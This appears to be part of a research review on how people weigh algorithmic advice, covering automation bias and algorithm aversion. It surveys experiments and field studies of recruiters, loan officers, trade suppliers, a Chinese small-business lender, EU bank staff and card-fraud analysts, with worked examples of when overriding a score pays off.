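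Suppose half the candidates are good, the signal is 0.7 and the effort of reading an application is valued at 0.1. When the AI's precision is 2, the candidate has a 70% chance of being good, so the recruiter reads the application and makes the right decision. When the precision is 4, the chance is about 93%, so she accepts the recommendation without reading the application and is wrong about 7% of the time. The more precise AI therefore leads to a less accurate decision. Her choice is reasonable because she saves more effort than she loses in accuracy, but her employer may see it differently.

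Dell'Acqua hired 181 recruiters to review 44 job applications each and pick out candidates with good maths skills. He built the applications from an international survey that had tested people's maths, so he knew how good each candidate was at maths. One group of recruiters had an AI that was right about 85% of the time, another had one that was right about 75% of the time, a third had perfect predictions, and a fourth had no AI. The recruiters knew how accurate their AI was and earned a bonus for accuracy. They got feedback on the first 12 applications, and the analysis used the other 32.

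Recruiters whose AI was 85% accurate followed it more often and spent less time on each application than those whose AI was 75% accurate. Their decisions were also somewhat less accurate. This difference was statistically significant when the score accounted for recruiters' confidence, but not when it only counted right and wrong decisions. Recruiters with either AI did better than those with none, and recruiters with perfect predictions did best.

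The experiment is good evidence that people work less hard with better AI, but weaker evidence that the final decisions get worse. The danger may be smaller in lending than in the model, because the model assumes that a careful person always finds the right answer. Even after careful reading, a loan officer can't know for certain whether a borrower will lose his job next year.

*What is Human in Judgment?* (2026) quotes an earlier review that found the same pattern elsewhere: people make more automation-bias errors with an aid that is always highly accurate than with one whose accuracy varies. But a more accurate aid also gives them fewer mistakes to follow, so a lender would usually be wrong to buy a worse system to keep its staff alert. For example, if a score is wrong on 2 files in 100 and an officer follows 80% of its mistakes, she makes 1.6 errors. If it is wrong on 10 and she follows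 only 40%, she makes 4.

### When people reject good advice instead

Research on algorithm aversion seems to show the opposite. In 2015, Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey reported that people avoid an algorithm after seeing it make a mistake. Jovchevski and colleagues cite the 2015 paper as evidence that people do this even when the algorithm demonstrably outperforms human judgement.

Logg, Minson and Moore (2019) then found the reverse in *Algorithm Appreciation*. In their experiments, lay people estimated something about a picture, or forecast how popular songs would be and whether people would be attracted to each other. They followed the same kind of advice more closely when they thought it came from an algorithm than from a person.

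The preference for the algorithm weakened when people had to choose between its estimate and their own. Professional forecasters also relied on the algorithm less than lay people did, and Logg and colleagues found that this hurt their accuracy. In Dell'Acqua's study, experienced recruiters likewise did worse than less experienced ones with the 85% accurate AI and with perfect predictions, but they did better with the 75% accurate AI, where independent thinking was useful.

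Aversion is most likely when someone has watched the algorithm fail, or when following it means giving up an opinion they already have, particularly if forming such opinions is their profession. Automation bias is most likely when the aid saves someone from having to form an opinion at all, when they are busy, and when the aid's mistakes are hard to notice. Much of the apparent conflict between the two comes from what the experimenters asked people to do. In studies of aversion, participants typically stop and choose whose judgement to use. The students in the flight simulator were busy with the joystick when a directive appeared, and they pressed the button without making that choice. The same person can easily show both aversion and automation bias, and the students' low ratings of the aid suggest that many did.

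Boston University's *Algorithm Appreciation* reports another suggestion, that people favour algorithms when they decide for others and resist them when they decide for themselves. Loan officers decide for others, so they would favour algorithms, but their experience should make them averse. The general research therefore doesn't predict how they will respond. There is also little sign that the public has a fixed attitude. In *In Praise of Computation*, people choosing between a human and an algorithm split about equally, and a significant number moved towards the algorithm after learning something about it.

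### Language models and their explanations

Newer systems haven't removed the problem. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) finds evidence of automation bias in AI-assisted decisions, including medical diagnosis, and says its size appears to vary with the task, the interface and accountability.

Unlike the flight aid, language models can explain their advice. *When Helpfulness Overrides Causal Caution* argues that fluent explanations make the advice more credible. The paper gives this as a reason for its study, not as a result, but experiments on explanations offer some support. According to *Trusting the Tool*, explanations can increase over-reliance, but they reduce it when checking the AI's answer is easy compared with doing the task alone.

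An explanation such as "declined because of three late payments since March" is useful to a loan officer because she can check it against the payment record. "Declined because the outlook for the sector is weak" may sound just as reasonable, but checking it could take her all afternoon, so she is more likely to accept it than to test it.

A bank might hope to avoid human inattention by having a language model do the checking. *Trusting the Tool* tests whether models have a similar weakness by measuring how far they defer to reports from a program that scans software for security flaws.

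### When is it wrong to defer?

Following wrong advice is sometimes a fault, and Jovchevski and colleagues distinguish two ways it can be. In weak automation bias, a person doesn't consult evidence that was readily accessible to her, which they regard as negligence when the stakes are high. In strong automation bias, she follows the recommendation despite having attended to evidence against it. They call this deference, meaning that she treats a judgement as more credible than her own simply because of where it comes from. They argue that deference weakens people's sense of themselves as legitimate decision-makers and conflicts with a duty to exercise human judgement in high-stakes decisions.

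They allow that deference can be rational, for instance when a system reliably outperforms people at something people can't verify. They also don't count errors caused by an unreasonable workload as bias. An officer who never opens the payslips because she has 200 files a day may not be biased, and whoever set her workload may be at fault.

Jovchevski and colleagues use an example from lending to answer the objection that deferring could be sensible when someone lacks confidence in her own answer. A loan officer thinks a small-business owner with irregular income is probably creditworthy, but isn't confident. The AI rates the owner as high risk. The officer knows that the data behind the score include too few gig workers, but follows it because it has usually been accurate. The researchers say the decision was biased if it proves to be incorrect.

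Knowing that the data on gig workers are thin doesn't tell the officer whether to follow the score. Suppose she is right about 60% of gig workers when she is unsure. If the score is right about 70% of them, she should follow it despite its flaw, and one bad outcome doesn't show otherwise. If the score is right about only 50%, she should back her own judgement. She can find out which is true only if the score is validated on gig workers.

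### From the cockpit to the credit file

Pilots have made similar errors, so inexperience doesn't fully explain the students' mistakes. In a 1992 simulator study that Jovchevski and colleagues describe, an automated checklist wrongly recommended shutting down an engine that wasn't on fire, and 75% of pilots did so. With a traditional checklist, 25% made the same mistake. A medical meta-analysis that *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026) cites found that wrong advice from decision-support systems made an incorrect clinical judgement 26% more likely. Automation bias also appears when people have only one task, which matters for loan officers because they have no second task to distract them.

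The numbers from the simulator don't apply to lending, though, because the students had gauges that were always right. A loan officer can check present facts in a similar way, such as whether the payslip matches the stated income, and failing to do so is the same error as not checking the gauges. To check a prediction about the future, she has only her own judgement, which may be less accurate than the score. If she follows a wrong prediction that nothing in the file contradicts, she hasn't made an obvious error.

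A loan officer who uses a credit score sees a skewed sample of its errors. Rejected applicants never get the chance to repay, so nearly every error she sees is a default by a borrower the score recommended. If visible mistakes put people off algorithms, she will tend to override approvals more than refusals, regardless of where the score is actually weak.

In card fraud, even an attentive reviewer may make omission errors. The students could have glanced at the gauges at any moment, but a reviewer who works through a queue of alerts never sees the payments that the software passed. She will miss any frauds among them, no matter how little she trusts the system.

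## Do people who grant loans follow the algorithm, and do they improve on it?

Researchers have also studied real lenders, which matters because experiments with students, pilots and recruiters can't settle how a loan officer will treat a score. People who grant loans often depart from the software's advice, contrary to what the flight simulator experiment suggests. Whether they should depends partly on how good their own judgement is. A car lender ran an experiment that helps to assess that judgement, because software and people decided applications separately.

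### Software against underwriters

In 2013 one of the ten largest car lenders in the United States introduced software that decided loan applications without a person's approval. The lender kept its human underwriters, who decide whether to lend and on what terms, and randomly assigned each application to the software or to an underwriter. *Rise of the Machines* (Jansen, Nguyen and Shams, 2021) compared the roughly 140,000 loans that resulted from about 2 million applications from 4,000 dealerships.

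The underwriters' loans had a profitability of 26.4%, and the software's were 2.7 percentage points (10.2%) more profitable. The software's loans were also 1.6 points (6.8%) less likely to default. The software charged about 0.44 points more interest, which explains some of the extra profit. But higher interest normally makes a loan harder to repay, so the lower default rate suggests that the software also chose better borrowers.

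Random assignment makes this strong evidence about the loans the lender made. It is weaker evidence about the lender's total profit, because a lender that charges higher interest may lose customers to competitors.

Jansen and colleagues offer two explanations. One is a conflict between the underwriter's interests and the lender's. Lenders bid against each other for these loans, and an underwriter can offer a low rate to win one. This lender required a higher rate and a special exception for risky borrowers who wanted more than 125% of the car's value, but just below that limit an underwriter could still offer them a competitive rate. If underwriters were exploiting the rule, their worst loans should cluster just below the limit, and they did. Among loans in that range, the software's were 8 percentage points less likely to default within three years than the underwriters', and its profit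 advantage grew to 7.5 points.

The other explanation is that people can't process complicated files well. Jansen and colleagues measured a loan's complexity by how far off predictions of default usually are for similar loans. According to the published version of *Rise of the Machines*, underwriters did about as well as the software on simple, low-risk loans, but their results got much worse as risk and complexity rose, while the software's stayed fairly steady. The software's profit advantage was about 4.2 points for borrowers who had both a low credit score and high debts, compared with 1.8 for everyone else.

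This is awkward for lenders that automate the easy applications and leave the hard ones to staff. But applications can be hard for different reasons. Assessing someone with a low score, two jobs and five debts is a matter of arithmetic, which software does well. If an applicant's income fell last year because he was renovating his shop, an officer can find that out by asking him.

### A slider for 428 lenders

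*Machine + Man* (Costello, Down and Mehta, 2019) tested what happens when people see a recommendation and may change it. The car lender's experiment can't show this because its software decided alone. The study used suppliers that act as lenders by delivering goods to other firms and letting them pay later. The average supplier had over 7,000 customers who owed it money.

These suppliers subscribed to Credit2B, a company that scored each of their customers from 0 to 100 and recommended how much credit to allow. At the end of November 2018, a randomly chosen half of 428 suppliers began seeing a slider on the screen, set to the recommended amount. Credit2B told them to move it if they had private information about the customer. The other half saw no change.

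Suppliers hadn't been following the recommendations closely. Across the sample, the amount a customer owed differed from the recommended limit by 62% on average, although about a quarter of the loans matched it almost exactly. After the slider appeared, the gap grew by 18% more among the suppliers who had it. They made many small cuts and a smaller number of large increases, but didn't lend more in total.

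Over the next two months, payment defaults fell by 13% more for suppliers with the slider. "Default" here means an overdue bill, not one that was never paid. Nearly all the improvement came from privately owned customers with no Facebook, Twitter or LinkedIn account. The slider made no detectable difference for listed customers or for private ones that used social media.

So the suppliers' own knowledge helped where the model had little information. In one comment that a supplier had recorded about a customer, the debtor promises, "Rest assured, we will eventually pay you guys", a kind of information that a payment history does not include.

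Where many suppliers competed for the same customer, the slider made late payment worse. Suppliers who had it also saw orders grow by 68% more, so they may have knowingly accepted slow payers to win sales. Costello and colleagues had only each supplier's total orders, so they couldn't check whether the extra orders came from slow payers. If the extra orders did, judging the overrides by late payments alone would make a sensible commercial decision look like a mistake.

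This experiment is good evidence that giving suppliers somewhat more freedom improved results, at least for two months. It doesn't show that people beat the model, because suppliers without the slider could also depart from the recommendation. Costello and colleagues didn't register their comparisons between types of customer in advance, which makes a chance finding more likely, although they had good theoretical reasons to expect private knowledge to matter most for obscure firms. Costello also sat on Credit2B's advisory board. The earlier research they cite is mixed. In one study, loan officers' discretion helped to predict defaults, and in another, loans that officers approved at their own discretion did no better or worse than the rest.

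### A few well-chosen disagreements

Costello and colleagues could see which customers benefited from discretion, but not what made a particular override right. Wang, Zhang and Lu (2025) studied this directly in *The Power of Disagreement*, a field experiment on loan applications. Across four conditions, human evaluators working with an algorithm had either a little or a lot of information about the applicant, and either saw the algorithm's reasons or didn't. People and the algorithm together made better decisions than either did alone.

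Lu says in an interview for ASU News' *Keeping tabs on the algorithm* that the improvement came from evaluators catching the algorithm's mistakes in a fairly small number of cases. The algorithm was already very accurate, and following it was usually sensible. Decisions got worse when evaluators disagreed with it too often.

The most useful warning sign was a recommendation that seemed to conflict with the reasons given for it, such as advice to refuse an applicant when most of the highlighted factors counted in his favour. Evaluators who could see the reasons didn't disagree with the algorithm much more often than those who couldn't, but they chose better cases to disagree about. As a result, they turned away fewer creditworthy applicants, with no significant rise in bad approvals. In *1 + 1 > 2?*, Lu and Zhang likewise found that evaluators at a large Asian microloan company did better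 when they had both plentiful information and explanations.

ASU News introduces the interview by writing that officers did better when they were "encouraged to critically evaluate" the recommendations, but Lu describes changing what evaluators could see. A bank that reads the introduction might tell its staff to be sceptical, yet flight-simulator students given similar instructions barely improved.

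At LendingClub, a US online lender, an algorithm prices loans and staff then review a random selection of the borrowers. *Second Opinions* (Woo, Kim and Ryu, 2026) compared reviewed and unreviewed borrowers with identical credit profiles and found that the reviewed borrowers paid significantly higher interest rates. The changes staff made to the rates also helped predict who would default, even after accounting for the algorithm's own prediction.

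A higher rate can itself push a borrower into default, so reviewers who raised rates might have caused the defaults they seemed to predict. Woo and colleagues conclude that this isn't the explanation, and that the reviewers were better at spotting hidden risk. They also think reviewers may have raised rates out of caution, because they were unsure about the algorithm or worried about their own position. Both could be true, because a reviewer who adds a little to every rate and a lot to the risky ones can tell risky borrowers from safe ones and still set rates too high on average.

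LendingClub's reviewers raised the software's prices, whereas the car lender's underwriters lowered them. The most likely reason, though this is a guess, is that the underwriters had to win the loan from a competitor, while the reviewers were checking a loan that already had a price. Incentives also explain much of what happened at a Chinese lender that gave its staff more freedom to overrule the software than any of these lenders did.

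### The lender that brought its loan officers back

*The Value of Man in AI + Man* (Chen, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) uses the records of a company in Zhejiang province that lends to small-business owners. From 2016 to 2020, the company's loan officers made the lending decisions. In 2021, an AI system took over completely. In mid-2023, the company hired experienced officers from other institutions and let them make the final decisions, with the AI as their advisor.

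It had two reasons to go back. Regulators had capped its interest rate at 24%, so the AI could no longer offset a borrower's risk by charging more. Competition had also pushed the company to lend to a wider range of small firms, and the available data was presumably less informative about them.

The AI uses over 20,000 variables, including credit records and purchase data, to recommend whether to lend, how much, at what rate and for how long. It suggests terms even when it recommends against lending. The company then assigns the application to a loan officer at random. She and the employee who took the application meet the applicant online for about half an hour, and then she makes her decision. She must write down her reasons, which show the researchers what information she had that the AI lacked.

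The study covers 18,490 loans that 24 officers approved in 2024. Their terms were much more generous than the AI's:

| Average terms | AI's recommendation | Officer's decision |
|---|---|---|
| Credit limit | CNY 126,947 | CNY 161,846 |
| Interest rate | 18.15% | 14.51% |
| Length of credit line | 16.6 months | 24.6 months |

The AI had advised refusing 60.9% of these approved loans, or about 11,260. Nobody can calculate how often officers overrode its advice to refuse, because Chinese privacy rules kept the company from storing the applications it refused. The rate would be 50% if the AI had advised refusing 22,500 applicants in all, and 10% if it had advised refusing 112,600.

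According to the company, loan officers rarely refused applicants the AI had approved. If seeing the AI's mistakes had made them distrust it, they would probably have overridden its approvals more often than its refusals. The company judged officers largely by how many loans they approved, and this seems to have influenced them more than the AI's errors did.

### Where the extra profit comes from

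The average loan earned CNY 13,153. Chen and colleagues estimate that it would have earned CNY 12,109 on the AI's terms, so the officers added CNY 1,044, or about 9%. But their decisions lowered the value of about 43% of the loans, sometimes by a large amount. The gain varied widely between loans, averaging CNY 0.21 per CNY 100 borrowed with a standard deviation of about CNY 6.2.

The 12,109 is hypothetical and depends heavily on how the researchers calculated it. In the loan they use as an example, the AI recommended a limit of CNY 100,000 at 15.8%, and the officer approved 200,000 at 13.8%. The borrower drew 100,000, and the company made a profit of 5,933. Because the AI's limit was half the officer's, the researchers assume that the borrower would have drawn half as much under it, or 50,000. The profit would then have been 3,491, so the officer appears to have added 2,442.

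But the borrower could have drawn the same 100,000 within the AI's limit. The company would then have earned about 6,982 (twice 3,491) on the AI's terms, and the officer would have cost it more than 1,000.

Chen and colleagues defend the assumption by showing that customers with higher limits borrow more, even after allowing for other differences between them. This defense is reasonable up to a point, but officers may also give higher limits to customers who have said they need more money. When Chen and colleagues assumed instead that customers would have borrowed the same amount whenever the AI's limit allowed it, their findings about what makes officers' decisions better or worse became much weaker.

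Most of the officers' apparent contribution came from lending larger amounts. A company could get much of that benefit without officers by setting the software to recommend higher limits.

The estimate also assumes that each borrower would have been as likely to default on the AI's terms as on the officer's. Liu (2026), in a discussion also titled *The Value of Man in AI + Man*, calls this the most troubling assumption. In a 2022 study of a Chinese small-business lender, which Chen and colleagues cite, Liu found that a machine-learning model outperformed loan officers, who used fewer of the available facts and gave more weight to striking ones.

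If an officer grants a loan against the AI's advice and the borrower defaults, the calculation counts the default against the AI as well as the officer. Chen and colleagues got broadly similar results when they repeated their analysis on loans that never defaulted, but that check excludes the cases in which overriding the AI does the most harm.

Generous overrides may cost the company little money, since it almost always recovers what it lent. It does this partly by visiting borrowers who have fallen behind and by contacting their relatives and business associates to shame them into paying. China also doesn't allow personal bankruptcy. Some of the cost of the overrides falls on borrowers who took on more debt than the AI estimated they could carry. The same officers might lose the lender money in a country where borrowers can go bankrupt.

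So it isn't clear that the officers beat the AI on average. The differences between kinds of loans are more informative, because errors in the estimate that affect all loans alike cancel out.

### Family support, home towns and busy hours

Chen and colleagues tested twelve features of a loan or its circumstances to see whether officers added more or less value when each was present. The last column shows how much the officer's contribution on loans with that feature differed from their contribution on other loans, in yuan per 100 yuan borrowed.

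| Feature | Share of loans | Difference |
|---|---|---|
| The officer's notes are long | 25% | +0.37 |
| Notes discuss the firm's prospects | 14% | +0.22 |
| Notes mention family support | 13% | +0.46 |
| Notes explain a lawsuit or odd cash flow | 15% | +0.44 |
| An existing client or acquaintance referred the borrower | 34% | +0.22 |
| Officer and borrower come from the same province | 5% | −1.00 |
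| The employee who took the application works in a remote area | 13% | −0.60 |
| The officer is behind colleagues in approvals | 41% | −0.70 |
| The borrower has loans elsewhere | 38% | −1.47 |
| The officer asks for documents the AI has already processed | 18% | −0.48 |
| Approval comes in a peak hour | 26% | −0.23 |
| Approval comes just before or after a holiday | 5% | −0.38 |

The first five rows concern soft information, and all are positive. In one case, the officer noted that the borrower's two daughters had little debt and were willing to support the business. In another, the family's debts had risen because of a home renovation that was now finished. Facts like these change the odds of repayment, and officers can learn them only through conversation.

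Liu points out that these benefits may be exaggerated because the data leave out refusals. An officer who hears good news and approves the loan writes the news down, but if she hears the same news and refuses anyway, the case is not in the data. Officers also have to give a reason for every decision, so some of their notes may justify decisions after the fact.

Chen and colleagues found that sharing a home province with the borrower reduced an officer's contribution by one yuan per hundred, more than twice what any kind of soft information added. They attribute this to leniency, although a shared province could in principle help her judge the borrower, since she may know the local trade or someone who knows the family. Remote areas also reduced officers' contribution. Chen and colleagues think this is because officers seldom visited the staff who took applications there, so those staff could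 misrepresent a borrower with little fear of discovery.

Pressure to approve loans affected far more cases. The company had put up a large screen in the meeting room that showed each officer's progress in real time, to make officers compete. Officers who had fallen behind made worse decisions, much as the car lender's underwriters did when they needed to win a bid.

The next two rows are meant to capture algorithm aversion, but they are less convincing. One officer told the researchers that "we have better judgement than the model", so the attitude did exist. But a borrower having loans elsewhere doesn't show what the officer thought of the AI. Chen and colleagues reason that such files are complicated, that AI is better at complicated files, and that an officer who changes the AI's terms anyway must be averse to it. The result fits the car lender's just as well if officers are bad at such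 cases.

Asking for documents that the AI has already read is even weaker evidence of aversion, because an officer who asks to see a bank statement may be checking, like the more careful participants in the space-capsule experiments. When Chen and colleagues included all twelve features in one analysis, the effect of these requests was no longer statistically significant.

The peak hours used to indicate fatigue were 10 to 11 in the morning and 4 to 5 in the afternoon. Few officers who start at eight are exhausted by ten, so in the morning, haste may be a better explanation than fatigue. The effect is among the smallest in the table.

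### What changed in July 2024

Until 1 July 2024, the company didn't explicitly consider the quality of an officer's loans when it evaluated her. It then began to give equal weight to the number of loans she approved and the default rate on those she had approved over the previous twelve months.

Chen and colleagues compared the two halves of the year. In the second half, notes about family support and business prospects were associated with a larger gain than in the first. Shared home provinces and remote areas no longer had a significant effect. The company would have hoped for these changes, since officers now had a reason to care whether a borrower repaid.

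Other problems got worse. Falling behind colleagues did more harm than before, perhaps because officers now had two targets to meet instead of one. The harm associated with the two supposed signs of algorithm aversion also grew. Busy hours and holidays, which had made no significant difference in the first half, now did. Chen and colleagues suggest that officers who were paid for quality tired themselves out by relying more on their own judgement.

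Comparing one half-year with the next can't prove that the new policy caused any of these changes. At about the same time, the company separated the loan department from the department that brings in applications, which was judged mainly by the number of approvals. The separation could have made officers stricter with friends and remote colleagues even without the change to the bonus.

### Did bank staff ignore the advice or follow it?

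All the lenders so far had an interest in profit. The European Commission's Joint Research Centre tested whether people would stop a biased AI from discriminating, but two public summaries of the experiment, both from its EU Policy Lab, seem to disagree about the result. According to *Fair decision-making* (2024), people who oversaw an AI "largely ignored" its advice. According to *Understanding the impact of Human-AI interaction on discrimination* (2025), they were just as likely to follow a biased AI as a fair one. *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making*, by Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues, reports the experiment in full.

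The participants were 1,411 professionals in Italy and Germany, of whom 705 worked in banking and the rest in human resources. The bank staff chose 12 times which of two strangers to lend to. The strangers were members of the public who had earlier received 100 units of experimental money, worth €4.30, which grew to 300. Each had then decided how much of the 300 to send back, so a good borrower was someone who had returned a lot without being required to.

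Of the bank staff, 225 had no AI, 239 had a fair one that did not use gender or nationality, and 241 had one that used both and favoured men and Germans. The researchers told participants which kind they had. The AI graded both candidates and showed how each characteristic contributed to the grade.

Even when the AI had graded one candidate two points above the other, participants chose that candidate only about 55% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. Most would have earned significantly more by always following the AI, but participants with an AI earned no more than those without one, so "largely ignored" is a fair description. The 2025 summary is also accurate, because participants gave the fair AI and the biased one the same small amount of weight.

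Even so, the advice had some influence. Without an AI, participants somewhat favoured women. With the fair AI this preference disappeared, and with the biased AI it became a preference for men. The biased AI also led to discrimination against Italians. The original preference for women was presumably slight enough for a small influence to reverse it. People can evidently pick up a system's bias even when they reject most of its advice.

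In Gaudeul and colleagues' experiment, participants relied too little on the algorithm's advice. The researchers conclude that this was algorithm aversion, but nobody got the same advice from a person, so the experiment can't show whether participants would have followed a person's advice more.

These results on choices combine hiring with lending, so the 55% isn't a figure for bank staff alone. *The Impact of Human-AI Interaction on Discrimination* (2025) does separate the two professions in its questionnaire results. Bank staff rated their reliance on the AI at about 2.5 on what appears to be a four-point scale, compared with nearly 2.9 for human resources staff. They also considered the AI less fair and less accurate than human resources staff did. Whether the AI was fair or biased made no significant difference to these ratings. The ratings are self-reports, so they are only weak evidence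 that bank staff followed the advice less.

The task was also very different from granting a loan, because the participants had no file to read, no customer to talk to and little money at stake. In interviews afterwards, some complained that they never found out whether their decisions or the AI's had been right, a difficulty that real loan officers share to some extent.

### When is an override worth making?

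An officer who wants to overrule a refusal needs information that the software lacks, and it has to be important enough to change the answer. How important depends on how close the case was. If *G* is the lender's gain on a loan that the borrower repays, *L* is its loss on one that he doesn't, and *p* is the probability of default, lending is worthwhile when

p < G ÷ (G + L)

If a loan earns 12,000 when the borrower repays and loses 48,000 when he doesn't, the loan officer should approve anyone whose probability of default is under 20%. She should refuse an applicant whom the software puts at 25%. But if she learns that his son will help with the payments, and this cuts the odds of default by a third, the probability falls to about 18% and she should lend. For an applicant at 50%, the same news lowers the probability only to 40%, so she should still refuse.

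Good overrides will therefore tend to be fairly rare, and most will concern borderline applicants. That fits what Lu found, but it makes the Chinese lender's 61% look odd, unless its officers turned away a very large number of other applicants. If officers regularly approve people whom the software would refuse, and the loans do well, the cut-off is probably too strict. The company should then change the cut-off instead of relying on 24 people to correct individual decisions.

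The information also has to be new to the software. Suppliers gained from using their discretion on obscure private firms but not on firms with a public presence, and the Chinese officers did best when they had learned something from the borrower. When an officer has only the same figures as the software, the car-loan experiment suggests that she should usually defer to it, especially on complicated files. LendingClub is the main evidence against this, because Woo and colleagues think the reviewers there drew better conclusions from the same information.

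Even an officer with valuable knowledge may use it badly if her employer rewards her for something else. Car loan underwriters who needed to win a bid, suppliers competing for a customer and officers shown to be behind on a meeting-room screen all made riskier or less profitable loans, though the suppliers may have had a good reason. A lender can check for this effect fairly easily by comparing overrides made under pressure with other overrides, provided it records which decisions were overrides and why.

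Nearly all this evidence concerns people who were more generous than the software, so it shows very little about what happens when an officer refuses someone the software would accept. The Chinese data contain no such cases, and most lending records don't show whether a refused applicant would have repaid. These studies also don't cover ordinary banks, where many people handle a large loan. HIIG, a German institute that studies the internet and society, observes that several people usually intervene at different stages of a bank's lending decision, and that most banks still use fixed rules instead of adaptive AI. In an ordinary bank, a whole committee may decide to override the software, and its members may not all have seen the same score.

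## Do people who review suspected credit fraud trust the system's alerts?

In card fraud, software makes most of the decisions and people review only the cases it sends them. There is very little direct evidence about how far these people trust its alerts. The closest evidence comes from two experiments with the same three analysts, and neither was designed to measure trust. Fraud is rare, so an analyst has good reason to doubt any single alert, even from a system that works well.

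### From the checkout to the review queue

*On the Importance of Application-Grounded Experimental Design for Evaluating Explainable ML Methods* (Amarasinghe, Rodolfa and colleagues, 2022) describes how one large online retailer handles payments. A model gives each transaction a risk score from 0 to 1,000. The retailer automatically approves anything under 500, which is 82.1% of transactions, and rejects anything above 617, another 3.2%. A fraud analyst reviews those in between, along with a few that other rules pick out. American Express divided the work in much the same way in the 1980s.

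The analyst sees the billing and shipping addresses, the items, the device and its location, and the history of the card or account. She can approve the payment, decline it, or escalate it to a senior analyst, who may phone the customer.

In *Microsoft Uses Machine Learning and Optimization to Reduce E-Commerce Fraud*, Nanduri, Jia and colleagues point out that manual reviewers and the bank that issued the card also make decisions after the merchant's software has made its own. An analyst might therefore approve a doubtful payment, expecting the bank to stop it.

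### Who pays for a mistake

When a fraudulent online purchase gets through, the real cardholder disputes the charge and usually gets the money back. The merchant loses the goods and pays a surcharge to the card processor. In other cases, such as many thefts where the card is used in a shop, the bank that issued the card often bears the loss. When software blocks an honest payment, the cardholder is inconvenienced and the merchant may lose the sale.

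Amarasinghe and colleagues put numbers on the retailer's losses, based on its data and on conversations with analysts. They estimate that approving a fraud costs three times the value of the purchase, partly because lax checks attract more thieves and can lead to penalties. Declining an honest purchase costs 0.8 times its value. This assumes a 50% chance of losing the sale and a 10% chance of losing later business worth three times as much. If *p* is the probability of fraud, declining is cheaper than approving when

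3*p* > 0.8(1 − *p*)

or when *p* is above about 21%. An analyst who thinks a payment has a 15% chance of being fraudulent should therefore approve it, if she has to choose between the two. Another merchant, or a bank, would have a different threshold.

### Why most alerts are false

Take 1,000,000 transactions, of which 1,000 are fraudulent. The software flags 90% of the frauds and 1% of the honest payments:

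| | Fraudulent | Honest | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 900 | 9,990 | 10,890 |
| Passed | 100 | 989,010 | 989,110 |
| Total | 1,000 | 999,000 | 1,000,000 |

Only about 8% of the alerts are fraud. An analyst who cleared every alert without reading it would be right about 92% of the time, but would let through all 900 frauds that the software had found. Catching 99% of frauds instead of 90% would raise the share of alerts that are fraud only to 9%, while halving the false alarms would raise it to 15%.

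An analyst can therefore trust the software and still clear nearly all of its alerts. Given the retailer's costs, she should approve a payment with an 8% chance of fraud unless something in the file makes fraud look more likely. But she risks getting so used to clearing alerts that she stops reading the files.

A reviewer may also have too many alerts to read. At six minutes each, 10,890 alerts would take almost 1,100 hours. *PixSim* (2026), a simulator of instant-payment fraud, uses six minutes as the median time for an analyst's review, but this figure is an assumption, made for lack of a public source. The simulator's figure for analysts' accuracy is also an assumption.

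*FIA Framework* (2025) says card-fraud analysts are overwhelmed by alerts and suffer from "alert fatigue". It gives this as a reason for building an AI assistant but does not measure it.

Research on other kinds of work can serve only as an analogy. Cybersecurity analysts also work through queues of mostly false alarms, and *Decision-Aware Trust Signal Alignment for SOC Alert Triage* (2026) cites interviews and similar studies that link large numbers of poor alerts to worse decisions. *Developing Visualisations to Enhance an Insider Threat Product* (2021) found that analysts who watch for employee misconduct seemed wary of AI-generated alerts. The developers hoped to reassure them by showing each AI-generated alert next to similar alerts from rules the analysts had set up themselves.

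In general experiments with AI assistants, *Adjust for Trust* (2025) found that people rejected more correct advice when their trust was low (correlations of −0.74 to −0.90) and followed more wrong advice when it was high (0.50 to 0.78). These correlations compare averages at each level of trust, so they exaggerate how well trust predicts a single decision. If false alarms lower fraud analysts' trust, they would presumably miss more of the frauds that the software flags, but these studies don't test that.

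### The frauds that no analyst sees

The other 100 frauds are among the 989,110 payments that the software passed, about one in every 9,900. *Case-Based Reasoning for Assisting Domain Experts in Processing Fraud Alerts* (Weerts, van Ipenburg and Pechenizkiy, 2019) describes the usual arrangement, in which analysts inspect only the cases that a model flags.

Cardholders find many of these frauds on their statements, so the bank eventually learns about them, although the analysts may not. Wrongly blocked payments are harder to count because the customer may use another card.

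In *When Can Fraud Operations Authorize Automation?*, Deng (2026) proposes checking a random sample of the payments that software would otherwise handle alone. The software could approve or block payments in a given score range only if enough recent checks supported it. All other payments would go to an analyst.

Deng also proves that past checks can't guarantee today's error rate without some assumption about how fast fraud changes. Two banks could have identical records up to this morning, yet all of today's automatic approvals could be fraudulent at one bank and none at the other. Neither bank could tell which it was until the disputes arrived. A bank therefore has to decide in advance how much change to allow for, and the more it allows for, the less it can automate.

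The method automated between 67% and 84% of cases in tests on three financial datasets. These tests used simulated checks and made no allowance for change. Too few checks delayed automation, while too many took up the time that automation was meant to save analysts.

Random checks take many reviews to find each fraud when fraud is this rare. Checking 1% of the passed payments in the example would nearly double the number of reviews and find about one fraud. A bank would probably find more by checking payments just below the alert threshold, but it would then have to adjust its estimate of the overall fraud rate because those payments aren't a random sample.

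### The same three analysts, tested twice

In *How can I choose an explainer?*, Jesus, Bento and colleagues (2021) gave three professional fraud analysts 1,300 real transactions from a retailer's review queue. They first showed the analysts only the transaction data, then added the model's score, and finally an explanation listing the six facts that most influenced the score. They tested three methods of producing these explanations. Amarasinghe and colleagues repeated the experiment with the same analysts and 500 transactions for each version of the screen.

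| What the analysts saw | Accuracy, Jesus | Time, Jesus | Accuracy, Amarasinghe | Time, Amarasinghe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Transaction data | 62% | 60 s | 77% | 79 s |
| Data and score | 51% | 45 s | 82% | 51 s |
| Data, score and explanation | 57–60% | 43–50 s | 81–83% | 58–67 s |

The score made analysts faster in both experiments, but it lowered their accuracy in the first and raised it in the second. The drop was significant only by a lenient standard (p = 0.08). In that experiment, Jesus and colleagues had also arranged for half the transactions to be fraudulent, compared with about 15% in the real queue. Analysts who are used to approving most payments will do badly when half of them are frauds. Amarasinghe and colleagues kept the real share and let the analysts escalate cases, so their experiment is the better guide.

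Accuracy is a poor measure here, because someone who approved every payment would have been 85% accurate, better than the analysts were with any version of the screen. The analysts' mistakes cost 9.5% of possible revenue without the score and 8.9% with it, which isn't a significant difference. Approving everything would have cost about 13%, assuming that frauds were about as large as other purchases. So the analysts were useful, even though they caught only about half the frauds with or without the score.

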